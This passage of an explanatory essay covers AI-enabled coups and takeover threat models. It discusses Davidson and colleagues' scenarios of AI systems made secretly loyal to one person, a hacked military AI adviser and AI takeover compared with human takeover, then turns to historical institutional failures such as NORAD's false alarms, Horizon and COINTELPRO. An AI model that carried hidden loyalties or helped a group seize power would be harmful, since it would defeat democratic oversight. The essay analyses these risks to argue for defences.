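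Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that research and development employs the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers worldwide. Fifty billion AI workers would be 2,500 times that workforce, while 5 million would be a quarter of it. A person who controlled 5 million AI workers would still be extraordinarily powerful, but it is less clear that they could secretly design and build an army before any government noticed, which is one of the routes to power that the report describes.

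### How people seize power now

A dataset by the political scientists Powell and Thyne, which Davidson and colleagues cite, records more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups have become less common in recent decades and tend to happen in countries that combine elements of democracy and autocracy. They have always been rare in mature democracies, but this is reassuring only if the reasons for it still apply once militaries are automated. Davidson and colleagues think one of the main reasons is that soldiers in these democracies are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

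In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh explains a military coup as a problem of coordination among officers. According to Davidson's summary to Filan, officers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to be on the winning side. They may all dislike the government and still defend it because each expects the others to. Plotters therefore try to make their success look inevitable. They capture a radio station and broadcast a believable announcement of victory, or they gather the senior commanders and declare that everyone in the room supports the coup. If nobody objects, each commander concludes that the others agree.

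Very small forces can win this way. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that only ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The same need for coordination can make a coup fail when soldiers hesitate, as in Moscow in August 1991.

If Singh is right, a plotter would not need to control every robot in an automated army. Davidson told Filan that 10% might be enough if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis. Davidson and colleagues also imagine officers hacking an AI adviser that most of the military consults and using it to tell everyone at once that the coup has already succeeded.

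But Singh's account also suggests a defence. Human officers give in to a coup because they can't safely find out what the others think. Robots that reliably defended an elected government would not need to guess what other robots would do. A government with an automated army could therefore be harder to overthrow than one with a human army, if the robots' designers had prepared them to resist a coup and nobody had tampered with them.

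Leaders who already hold office have a slower route, which political scientists call backsliding. They fill the courts and the legislature with loyalists and remove the checks on their power one by one. Davidson and colleagues list Venezuela, Hungary and Poland among the relatively mature democracies where this has happened. Such leaders still have to justify their actions to the many people whose cooperation they need, but AI could reduce their need for cooperation. It could also let a government fully use legal powers that it lacks the staff to exercise, for instance by investigating the taxes of everyone who donates to the opposition. Leaders have already taken this route without AI, so it has more historical support than a coup by robots.

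When Filan asked how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, Davidson said about 10% but called the number "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that a few people would control very powerful AI and would want somewhat more power. He was less sure that any of them would do something egregious, or that it would work. Two steps with a 40% chance each would give 16%, and Davidson wondered aloud whether his estimate should be higher, since either a company or a president might attempt a coup.

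A population can also lose power when nobody tries to take it, which writers on AI call gradual disempowerment. A company might replace its staff with AI because AI is cheaper, and its competitors might then do the same to survive. A ministry might automate its offices to shorten queues. Together, such decisions would make the state less dependent on its citizens' labour, taxes and military service, and so give it less reason to listen to them. Davidson and colleagues describe part of this process by comparing AI to natural resources such as oil. Governments that live on resource revenue rather than taxes from citizens often become less accountable, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might too. Davidson and colleagues worry that this would make coups easier. In gradual disempowerment, however, the loss of influence is itself the harm, and measures for detecting conspirators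 would not prevent it. This kind of harm resembles error more than misuse, even if no single decision is a mistake.

### Whether a human ruler would be worse than an AI

Davidson and colleagues fear that someone who seized power with AI could replace even close allies with machines and might never have to give that power up. Davidson (2025) compared this outcome with a takeover by AI itself in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labelled a rough research note. He leaned towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad.

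Davidson first compares the average human with the average AI. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people often still benefit from it. Developers can monitor an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. The models of early 2025 seemed to him kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. He therefore expects the average AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

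But the average human doesn't seize power, and the average AI might not either, so the relevant comparison is between the humans and the AIs that would. This can reverse the result. Suppose values are scored on a scale where higher is better, and scores in both groups follow a bell curve. Suppose humans average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, while AIs average 70 with a standard deviation of 30. If only those who score below 20 would seize power, about one human in 700 and one AI in 20 would do so. Those humans would average about 17, and those AIs about 8. Although AIs are better on average in this example, the ones that seize power are worse than the humans who do, because AI scores vary much more.

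Davidson illustrates this point with a graph but then questions whether the graph is right. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its goals are than on how strongly it respects laws and other people's control. Developers could fail to make an AI accept limits but still make it care about human welfare, so a takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI's values were bad.

A similar selection applies to humans, and Davidson expects that a person who seized control of the world would probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. Such a person might also be sadistic or want revenge, traits that he thinks an AI is less likely to have. But some people behave badly because it helps them get ahead, and they might behave better once they had everything. Davidson's main doubt about his argument is that developers may train future AI mostly on automated tasks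 and reward it for finishing the work rather than for kindness. An AI with the resulting drives might fill the future with things of little value to anyone.

Readers disputed the argument in comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* at LessWrong, an online forum. One objected that AI systems often learn goals different from the ones their trainers intended. In one known case, a system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. The commenter saw no reason to expect the goals of a much more complex AI to be recognisably human. The commenter also argued that an AI takeover was much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction, because almost nobody wants everyone else dead, and even a tyrant usually wants something from other people, if only their fear.

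Another commenter answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler protected his inner circle while he committed genocide, but he needed its help. A ruler who could replace everybody with more agreeable machines might do so. The first commenter replied that survivors of even a terrible regime might one day recover, which would be impossible after extinction.

The right comparison also depends on the decision it is meant to inform. One reader noted that someone considering work on alignment should compare worlds where alignment barely fails with worlds where it barely succeeds. A nearly aligned AI might keep some human values, so the average AI takeover is the wrong benchmark. None of these arguments is backed by evidence about a ruler who depends on nobody, and the disagreement seems unlikely to end soon. But a human takeover could be catastrophic even if an AI takeover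 would be worse.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

Davidson and colleagues want to prevent any small group from directing enough AI to seize a country. They recommend that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups, check it for secret loyalties and protect it even from their own senior executives. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

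Competition between AI companies could help here, although it can also make them careless. Davidson told Filan that two independent companies would provide much of the protection. Each could use its own AI to look for secret loyalties in the other's. One company's AI might operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down. This would work only if the companies didn't collude and their AIs were about equally capable, because a much weaker AI could miss what a stronger one had hidden. For similar reasons, Davidson and his co-authors advise governments not to merge AI development into a single national project unless that is needed to reduce other risks.

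Preventing a coup may require giving more people access to AI, which makes it harder to keep AI away from terrorists. Davidson and colleagues would make AI that is good at political strategy public where possible. Where it stays private, they would give the same access to auditors, legislators from several parties and other trusted groups. They think publishing this ability is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but the same can't be said of skill at making weapons. Every additional group with access to dangerous AI is another group from which a terrorist or foreign spy could steal it.

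AI that obeyed the law instead of a leader would obstruct many plots, but someone has to interpret the law. If the AI always deferred to a supreme court, the judges could take over by issuing a ruling. Davidson and colleagues note that human soldiers would probably ignore judges who claimed the powers of the president and the legislature. If the AI followed the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers would have the same opportunity. Filan worried about the opposite problem, that AI might enforce the law too well. The United States, for example, exists because some British colonies broke away illegally. Davidson agreed that once AI runs the army and the government, its training will have settled which side it takes in such a dispute, perhaps without anybody thinking about it.

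A leader strong enough to attempt a coup may also be strong enough to remove these protections first. Davidson and colleagues admit that this is a real risk, but they reply that no one person can remove all the protections alone, and that protections are harder to attack if they work efficiently and people understand the reasons for them. They add that some leaders might never consider a coup unless they saw a clear opportunity, and they hope that powerful people who don't know who will end up with the most power will agree to limits now. This hope is weakest where one person already dominates. The report's remedies are specific to democracies, and Davidson told Filan that he sometimes feels hopeless about countries such as China and Russia, whose rulers have, in his view, already completed at least half of the process.

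Fear of a coup can also become a reason to seize power. Davidson and colleagues say a plotter might be motivated by the belief that failing to act would lead to a catastrophe or to someone else's extreme misuse of AI. In one of their scenarios, the head of a national AI project fears what the Pentagon will do with his technology and makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president tries to escalate a conflict, the project head surrounds the White House with robots and declares himself head of state. A president could reason in the same way about AI companies. Filan suggested that a president who put loyal AI throughout the government would do so partly to stop other people's coups, and Davidson agreed that this was possible if a company looked likely to attempt one. The president could use an exaggerated warning about such a company as well as a true one. If the president's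 control of the robots was arguably legal, people who resisted him would appear to be the ones plotting a coup.

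## History: powerful institutions that failed by mistake

Institutions have ruined or endangered people even when nobody in them was plotting to seize power or do harm. In several cases, the institution ran powerful systems that it did not fully control, and investigators have reconstructed the failure in enough detail to show who knew of the danger and why they didn't stop it.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

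On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a large Soviet attack. The same warning appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the American nuclear bomber force. NORAD launched ten fighters, according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive. The plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that bomber crews also boarded their planes, and that after six minutes satellite data failed to confirm the attack.

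Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was asleep when his military assistant phoned to say that about 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so he waited for a second call to confirm the attack. The second call put the number at 2,200. He was a minute away from ringing Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. The story comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former colleague. The National Security Archive links it to the false alarm of November 1979, while *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a study of near nuclear use, dates it to another false alarm in June 1980.

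NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both caused it. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, a story that is still common but that the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

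NORAD could have tested its software on separate computers. It built a $16 million site for this after the false alarm of November 1979, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, GAO. GAO had been criticising the computer project since 1978. Military chiefs had made NORAD use a standard type of computer that was too limited for the work, so NORAD had to postpone 49 of its requirements for missile warning. GAO found that the Air Force still accepted the deficient system in September 1979. GAO blamed the false alarms on faulty procedures and missing software checks, not on the choice of computer. Its earlier warnings were about poor management of the project and did not predict this failure.

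NORAD regularly tested its communication lines by sending warning messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip worth 46 cents began replacing some of the zeros with twos, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The fault recurred three days later. Unlike in November, NORAD launched no fighters, which suggests that it had learned something. It then changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled real warnings, and gave its staff a display of what the computers were sending.

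Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told Carter to expect more false alerts, but assured him that the people reading the data would prevent any irretrievable action. They did so in both years, with the help of radars and satellites that did not share the fault in NORAD's computers. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert might respond in kind and start a chain reaction, a defence official could not assure them that this wouldn't happen.

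The Soviet Union had a false alarm of its own shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when its satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was covering a colleague's shift at the control centre. His instructions required him to pass the warning on at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to retaliate. But Petrov thought five missiles were far too few for a first strike, and the system could not identify their trails. He reported a false alarm and waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that sunlight reflecting off American territory might have triggered the alarm.

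Petrov is often credited with preventing a nuclear war. Lewis and colleagues are more cautious, since a superior might have reached the same conclusion. They also cite a former Soviet general who said such alarms were frequent. Officers may therefore have learned to distrust the system, which was fortunate that night but suggests that relying on it was a poor decision.

Lewis and colleagues list 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which they think nuclear weapons were nearly used. Only Petrov's alarm and the two at NORAD began with a fault in a warning system. Most of the others grew out of confrontations in which governments were deliberately threatening each other, such as the Cuban missile crisis and the standoff between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. The list is therefore not a count of accidents, and it could only include near misses that people survived and recorded.

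### An anthrax leak and a shuttle launch

Anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk on 2 April 1979, and people downwind breathed them in without noticing. Unlike a false alarm, the leak gave people no time to discover the mistake before it did harm. At least 66 people died over the following weeks. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records.

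Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid notes and tissue samples showing that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the regional party chief at the time of the leak, admitted that the military was responsible. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist who had once found the official explanation plausible, published decisive evidence with his colleagues in 1994. They had interviewed survivors and relatives and mapped where the victims were during the day on 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line, and weather records showed that the wind had blown that way. The team estimated that less than a gram of spores could have caused the outbreak.

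Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the Soviet weapons programme, wrote in his memoirs that a worker had removed a clogged filter and a supervisor had not recorded this in the logbook, so the next shift started the machinery without a filter. Alibek heard this second-hand, and Moscow has never published an investigation that would confirm it. If he is right, a logbook entry could have prevented the leak. The laboratory's work violated a treaty banning biological weapons and the state denied doing it, so no outside inspector could have insisted on better precautions. Secrecy probably also led to deaths after the leak. Some people fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores, so an immediate warning could have let doctors give them antibiotics in time.

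Openness doesn't guarantee safety either. NASA worked largely in public, and its engineers knew of the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and killed all seven people aboard. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas had damaged some of the rings as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could kill people.

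On the evening before Challenger's launch, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 °C), the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to discuss the decision, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. The officials who made the final decision never learned of the dispute. NASA was under pressure to fly more often. It had promised 24 flights a year by 1990 but flew nine in 1985.

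The presidential commission that investigated the disaster found that the evidence against launching was stronger than anyone on the call had realised. The people on the call had looked at temperatures only for flights on which heat had damaged the rings, and saw no clear pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that heat had damaged the rings on all four flights at 63 degrees or below, but on only 3 of the 20 at 66 degrees or above. They already had these figures, and a careful analyst could have made the comparison in an hour.

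### Software that accused innocent people

The British Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed that money was missing when it wasn't, and the Post Office held the postmasters who ran the branches liable for the supposed losses. According to the first volume of findings by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of Fujitsu, the system's supplier, knew before the launch that Horizon could produce false data, and some senior Post Office staff also knew, or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that the data was always accurate.

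Williams estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people based on evidence from Horizon. Another 50 to 60 people, perhaps more, were prosecuted but not convicted. When he finished the volume, about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation, and he expected more to come forward. Families told the Post Office that 13 people had killed themselves because of false shortfalls. Williams could not establish that Horizon caused all these deaths, but he considers it a real possibility.

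Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office introduced the system. Each had little chance of proving anything, since Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the technical evidence. In England and Wales the Post Office also investigated and prosecuted many cases itself, although it was the supposed victim. From 2000, English courts presumed that a computer had worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it hadn't.

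The trade magazine Computer Weekly reported the stories of seven postmasters in 2009. In 2015 the Post Office dismissed the independent investigators it had hired, and it later spent more than £100 million fighting postmasters in court, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The postmasters won in the High Court in 2019, twenty years after the system's launch. By 30 September 2026 the authorities had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*.

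The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has five volumes left to publish, including its detailed account of who knew what, and is giving the people it criticises a chance to respond. Its findings so far make it hard to describe the whole affair as a mistake. Nobody seems to have designed Horizon to ruin postmasters, but employees who knew about the faults let the prosecutions continue. Their conduct is closer to what Critch and Russell call wilful indifference.

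The false debts from Australia's Robodebt scheme resemble the imaginary finance ministry's even more closely. From 2015 the government compared people's welfare records with their annual tax records, and often divided a year's income evenly across 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost their job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging would show them earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of unemployment, so they would appear to owe money. People in this position had to prove that they didn't, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

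Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this method did not comply with the law. Ministers needed to deliver savings, and officials went ahead without changing the law. Staff who dealt with the debts also objected. One of them, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department in 2017 to explain why the debts were wrong. That year Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on an appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme, and few people heard of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind.

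The government stopped relying on averaging in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. In 2021 a Federal Court judge put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from roughly 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid something. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme took about five years to correct, much less than Horizon, but it affected far more people. A few lawyers could see the flaw at the start, so the delay had little to do with technical difficulty.

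### Are such failures inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however hard people try to run them safely. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one event quickly triggers the next and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, not because they are frequent.

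Perrow thought that trying to make these systems safer could backfire. Backup devices add parts that may interact unexpectedly. Operators on the spot need freedom to improvise because the systems are complex, but they also need to follow strict central procedures because the systems are tightly coupled. An organisation can't fully have both. He therefore concluded that people should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

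The NORAD alarm of 1979 fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents well. Nobody expected test software to reach the live display, and within moments the false warning had reached the forces that would respond to it. But Horizon and Robodebt don't fit, because the institutions had years to stop. Perrow didn't regard Challenger as a normal accident either, since people knew about the faulty part and flew with it anyway.

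In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, explained why they had done so. She introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way people come to accept problems that the design did not allow for, because those problems have not yet led to disaster. NASA's engineers originally expected no damage to the rings. When they found some, they studied it and decided that the rings had enough margin to withstand it. The shuttle then returned safely, which seemed to confirm their judgement, and they used the same reasoning to accept worse damage later. According to Vaughan, the managers followed the safety rules rather than knowingly breaking them to meet a schedule, so punishing rule-breakers would not have solved the problem.

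The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 supported Vaughan's theory. Pieces of foam had often broken off the shuttle's fuel tank without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat this as routine. Then a piece damaged Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The theory explains less about Horizon. The Post Office did become used to unexplained shortfalls, but it also told courts that Horizon's data was reliable when some of its employees knew otherwise, which habit alone does not explain.

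Other researchers studied organisations that rarely fail. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, observed aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found leaders who put safety first, backups for equipment and people, constant training, and junior staff with real authority. Even a low-ranking sailor could stop flights if something on a carrier's deck looked wrong. In one well-known case, a sailor reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commander diverted the aircraft waiting to land and later praised him in public.

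This research shows that complex and dangerous work can go well for long periods. But carrier crews and air traffic controllers have had decades of practice to draw on, and their mistakes are usually obvious at once. The Post Office also had constant evidence that something was wrong, because postmasters kept complaining, but it interpreted that evidence as a sign of theft.

### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two schools against each other in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose the American nuclear forces because their record seemed to favour the optimists. The military had ample money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war, and no such war had happened. If even these forces had repeatedly come close to disaster for the reasons Perrow gave, that would support his theory more strongly than similar failures at a badly run factory.

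Sagan searched the archives and found many dangerous incidents that few people had known about. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, the signal for pilots to take off in fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

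In the same week, a radar station in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Its operators had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack. The NORAD alarm of 1979 repeated this type of mistake 17 years later. Sagan thought that organisations learn poorly from such incidents because people hide what might embarrass them and investigators prefer to blame an individual or a component. According to the National Security Archive, he criticised officials for attributing the later alarms to the wrong tape or a cheap chip rather than to the design of the system.

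He also found that a safeguard could be dangerous. The Air Force kept a bomber armed with hydrogen bombs circling near its radar base at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if contact with it was lost. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles away. If it had hit the base, the loss of both the radar and the bomber might have looked like the start of a Soviet attack.

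Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, but did not claim that an accidental nuclear war was bound to happen soon. His findings show that discipline and money did not prevent serious errors, but they are weaker evidence that disaster was close. In each case somebody or something stopped the error from spreading, as the Berkeley researchers would expect from good backups. A supporter of Perrow can call that luck, which makes Perrow's theory hard to refute because it seems compatible with both accidents and their absence. La Porte and Rochlin also objected that they had never claimed good organisation could make failure impossible. They had described a few unusual organisations, without promising that others could copy them.

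### Would capable AI make such failures rarer?

In most of these cases, somebody noticed the problem and managers ignored or silenced them. Capable AI could make warnings harder to miss. It could have read every call about Horizon and found that unconnected branches were reporting similar losses. But some employees of Fujitsu and the Post Office already knew about the faults, so a report to their managers alone might have changed nothing. The report would have been more useful to a regulator or a court. An office that replaced its staff with AI would also lose people like Taylor, and a department that ignored its own lawyers might not want an AI that objected as she did.

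Pressure to deliver is likely to remain. AI could run in an afternoon the tests that now take months, and it could have made the temperature comparison for Challenger in seconds. An organisation might use the time saved to test more thoroughly, or it might launch sooner. Robodebt is a reason to expect at least some to choose speed. Automation let the Australian government pursue far more debts than its staff could have checked one by one. The prospect of savings made officials reluctant to ask whether the debts were real, and the savings expected from more capable AI would be larger.

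AI could help most where there is no independent check. A postmaster could rarely afford a computing expert, but might be able to afford an AI with similar skills. The AI would also have needed the Post Office's records, as a human expert did. Seema Misra, a postmaster, had a computing expert on her side when she stood trial in 2010, and the jury still convicted her. The Post Office had failed to disclose evidence, and after that evidence became public, the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021.

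A second AI is also a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two warning systems each raise a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both would do so on the same day only once in a million days. If the second were a copy of the first and received the same data, they would be wrong together on one day in 1,000, and their agreement would make people more confident in a false warning. The radars were useful to NORAD in 1979 because they were a different kind of system and did not depend on its computers.

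Checks also take time. Brzezinski avoided waking the president with a false report because he waited for confirmation, and Petrov stopped to ask why an attacker would launch only five missiles. AI could help people in their position by comparing the available data within seconds. But if a government feared that its enemy's AI would act just as fast, it might let its own AI respond without waiting for a person. The Soviet Union moved toward this kind of automation in the 1980s. According to the National Security Archive, its Perimeter system could launch a partly automatic nuclear strike if nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership had been lost. A few officers in a bunker would have made the final decision.

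## History: states and groups that did harm on purpose

The officials behind Robodebt wanted savings, and the false debts were a by-product. Other people in power and some private groups have pursued aims that were harmful in themselves, or continued a policy after learning it was killing people. None of them had AI, so their cases show how much harm they could do without it and what stopped them from doing more.

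### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong, the leader of Communist China, launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise a poor farming country within a few years. The state merged farms into communes, put peasants to work on irrigation schemes and backyard steel furnaces, and took grain from the countryside to feed the cities and pay for foreign machinery. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes how completely the state controlled food. Families could not store their own grain, ate in communal kitchens and could not move away when the kitchens ran out.

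Local officials competed to report record harvests because they feared that the party would punish anyone who seemed to doubt the campaign. According to an EBSCO reference article, the government one year announced a harvest of 375 million tons of grain when the country had produced only about 200 million. Party leaders met at Lushan in the summer of 1959. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, had seen the state of the countryside and criticised the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a purge of "rightists". Honest reporting became even more dangerous, and that autumn the state took too much grain from a poor harvest. Mortality peaked the following spring.

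Estimates of the deaths in China's Great Leap Forward include 16.5 million by the demographer Ansley Coale, 30 million by Judith Banister, and 45 million by the historian Frank Dikötter, who used local party archives. *Did Mao Really Kill Millions in the Great Leap Forward?*, a Monthly Review essay that disputes the usual account, gives 16.5 million as the figure in official Chinese sources. Many deaths went unregistered, so demographers have to estimate how many more people died than would have died in normal years. China had about 650 million people, so assuming a normal death rate one per thousand higher lowers the three-year total by about 2 million. Researchers also disagree about how many deaths the records missed. Even 45 million was about 1.5% of the world's population at the time, well below the 10% that Grey and Segerie require for a catastrophe.

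Meng and colleagues found that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to avoid mass deaths. But the food was unevenly distributed, and more people died in regions that produced more grain. The state had set each region's quota in advance from past harvests and could not easily change it. If it meant to leave everyone 200 kilos of grain, it would demand 200 kilos per person from a fertile region with an expected harvest of 400, and 50 from a poorer region with an expected harvest of 250. If both harvests then fell by 30%, the fertile region would have 80 kilos per person left and the poorer one 125. Meng and colleagues calculate that this rigid system explains 32–43% of the deaths. They cite another study that attributes about 16% to the radicalism of local politicians.

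The famine began largely as an error, since there is little sign that Mao wanted peasants to starve. But he then kept the policy and punished the people who told him what was happening, which was worse than an error. The state's monopoly on food and the silence of its officials made the famine larger. It ended when the same leaders took less grain from the villages and imported some from abroad. Nobody outside the party had the power to make them do so earlier.

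### Would a democracy have stopped the famine?

In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen wrote that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. He thinks famines are easy to prevent if a government makes a serious effort, for instance by creating jobs so that poor people can buy food. A government that faces elections, opposition parties and critical newspapers has to make that effort. China had none of these, and its policies went uncorrected for three years. India had famines under British rule until 1943 but, according to Sen, none after independence, despite severe droughts.

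Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) tests Sen's claim against the famine of 1966–67 in the Indian state of Bihar, when India was a democracy. Whether Bihar refutes Sen depends on how many people died and how many deaths make a famine "substantial", a qualifier that makes his claim harder to refute. Other critics point to undemocratic governments that avoided famine. Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) gives Kenya as an example, and Hyun's *The Great Leap Famine and Amartya Sen* (2019) argues that an authoritarian government can prevent famine if it is accountable and allows a free exchange of ideas. These cases suggest that honest information may matter as much as elections, though they don't contradict Sen, who never said that every dictatorship has famines.

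Sen's argument also works best for harm that everyone can see. He and Jean Drèze pointed out in 1989 that ordinary poverty and disease kept India's death rate above China's, and that the extra deaths every eight years or so outnumbered those in the Chinese famine. Democracy did not end those deaths, which attracted much less attention than a famine.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards began secretly expanding its own programme on a large scale. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme, many without knowing its full purpose. The United States had renounced such weapons in 1969, but some Soviet officials assumed the Americans were cheating too.

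The Soviet biological weapons programme is a clear case of a harmful goal, because the people with full authority over its laboratories were preparing to kill on a huge scale. No one has shown that they used the weapons in a war, and the programme's worst known toll came from the accidental leak at Sverdlovsk.

Money and secrecy let the programme grow, and the convention provided no inspections that might have exposed it. Western governments were suspicious but had little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments then pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, to end it. Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and ordered it to stop, although Russia has never opened its military laboratories to foreign inspectors. The need for so many workers did not prevent the programme,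 but it meant that many people could reveal parts of it. Even so, about 17 years passed before one of them revealed enough to confirm Western suspicions.

### COINTELPRO

Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme to disrupt political groups in the United States. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a Senate staff report, counted 2,370 approved actions. Agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people fired, and encouraged violent groups to fight each other. They spread false rumours that members of these groups were police informers, which could get them killed. George Moore, a senior FBI official, was sure that nobody had died as a result of the actions in his area. When asked whether that was due to luck or planning, he replied that it "just happened that way".

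The FBI first targeted the Communist Party, which had been involved in Soviet espionage. It then added a small socialist party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, black organisations, and the "New Left", a label that nobody at the agency could define. In one case it targeted two students for defending the use of a four-letter word. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) describes a long campaign against Martin Luther King. The FBI bugged his hotel rooms and sent him a recording, with a note that he and his advisers understood as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. Officials justified the campaign partly on the grounds that King might one day abandon non-violence.

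COINTELPRO resembles the case of the ministry official who searched for dirt on an opposition party, except that the FBI agents had their superiors' support. Many of the agents believed they were protecting the country. The case gives little support to the theory that human staff restrain their leaders by refusing. A man who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years testified that he had never heard anyone there, himself included, ask whether a planned action was legal. Outside supervision was no better. One former attorney general said he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and another said he could not have stopped it.

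In March 1971 the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI formally ended COINTELPRO the next month "for security reasons". The television reporter Carl Stern and others then sued for more documents, according to Wikipedia's *COINTELPRO*. In January 1975, a month after the New York Times reported that the CIA had spied on anti-war activists, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to investigate the intelligence agencies. The committee, under Senator Frank Church, interviewed about 800 witnesses and went through 110,000 documents, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. It found that the FBI had done much more than the stolen files showed, according to HeinOnline (2026), a legal database. In 1976 the Senate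 set up a permanent committee to oversee intelligence, and a 1978 law created a special court to issue surveillance warrants.

Secrecy and a large stock of personal files made the FBI's abuse possible, but the need for secrecy also limited it. The FBI could wreck a marriage with an anonymous letter, but it would have had to convince a court to imprison the husband. The program ran for 15 years before a burglary exposed it, and the Church Committee found three similar operations that took place after it had officially ended.

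### Aum Shinrikyo

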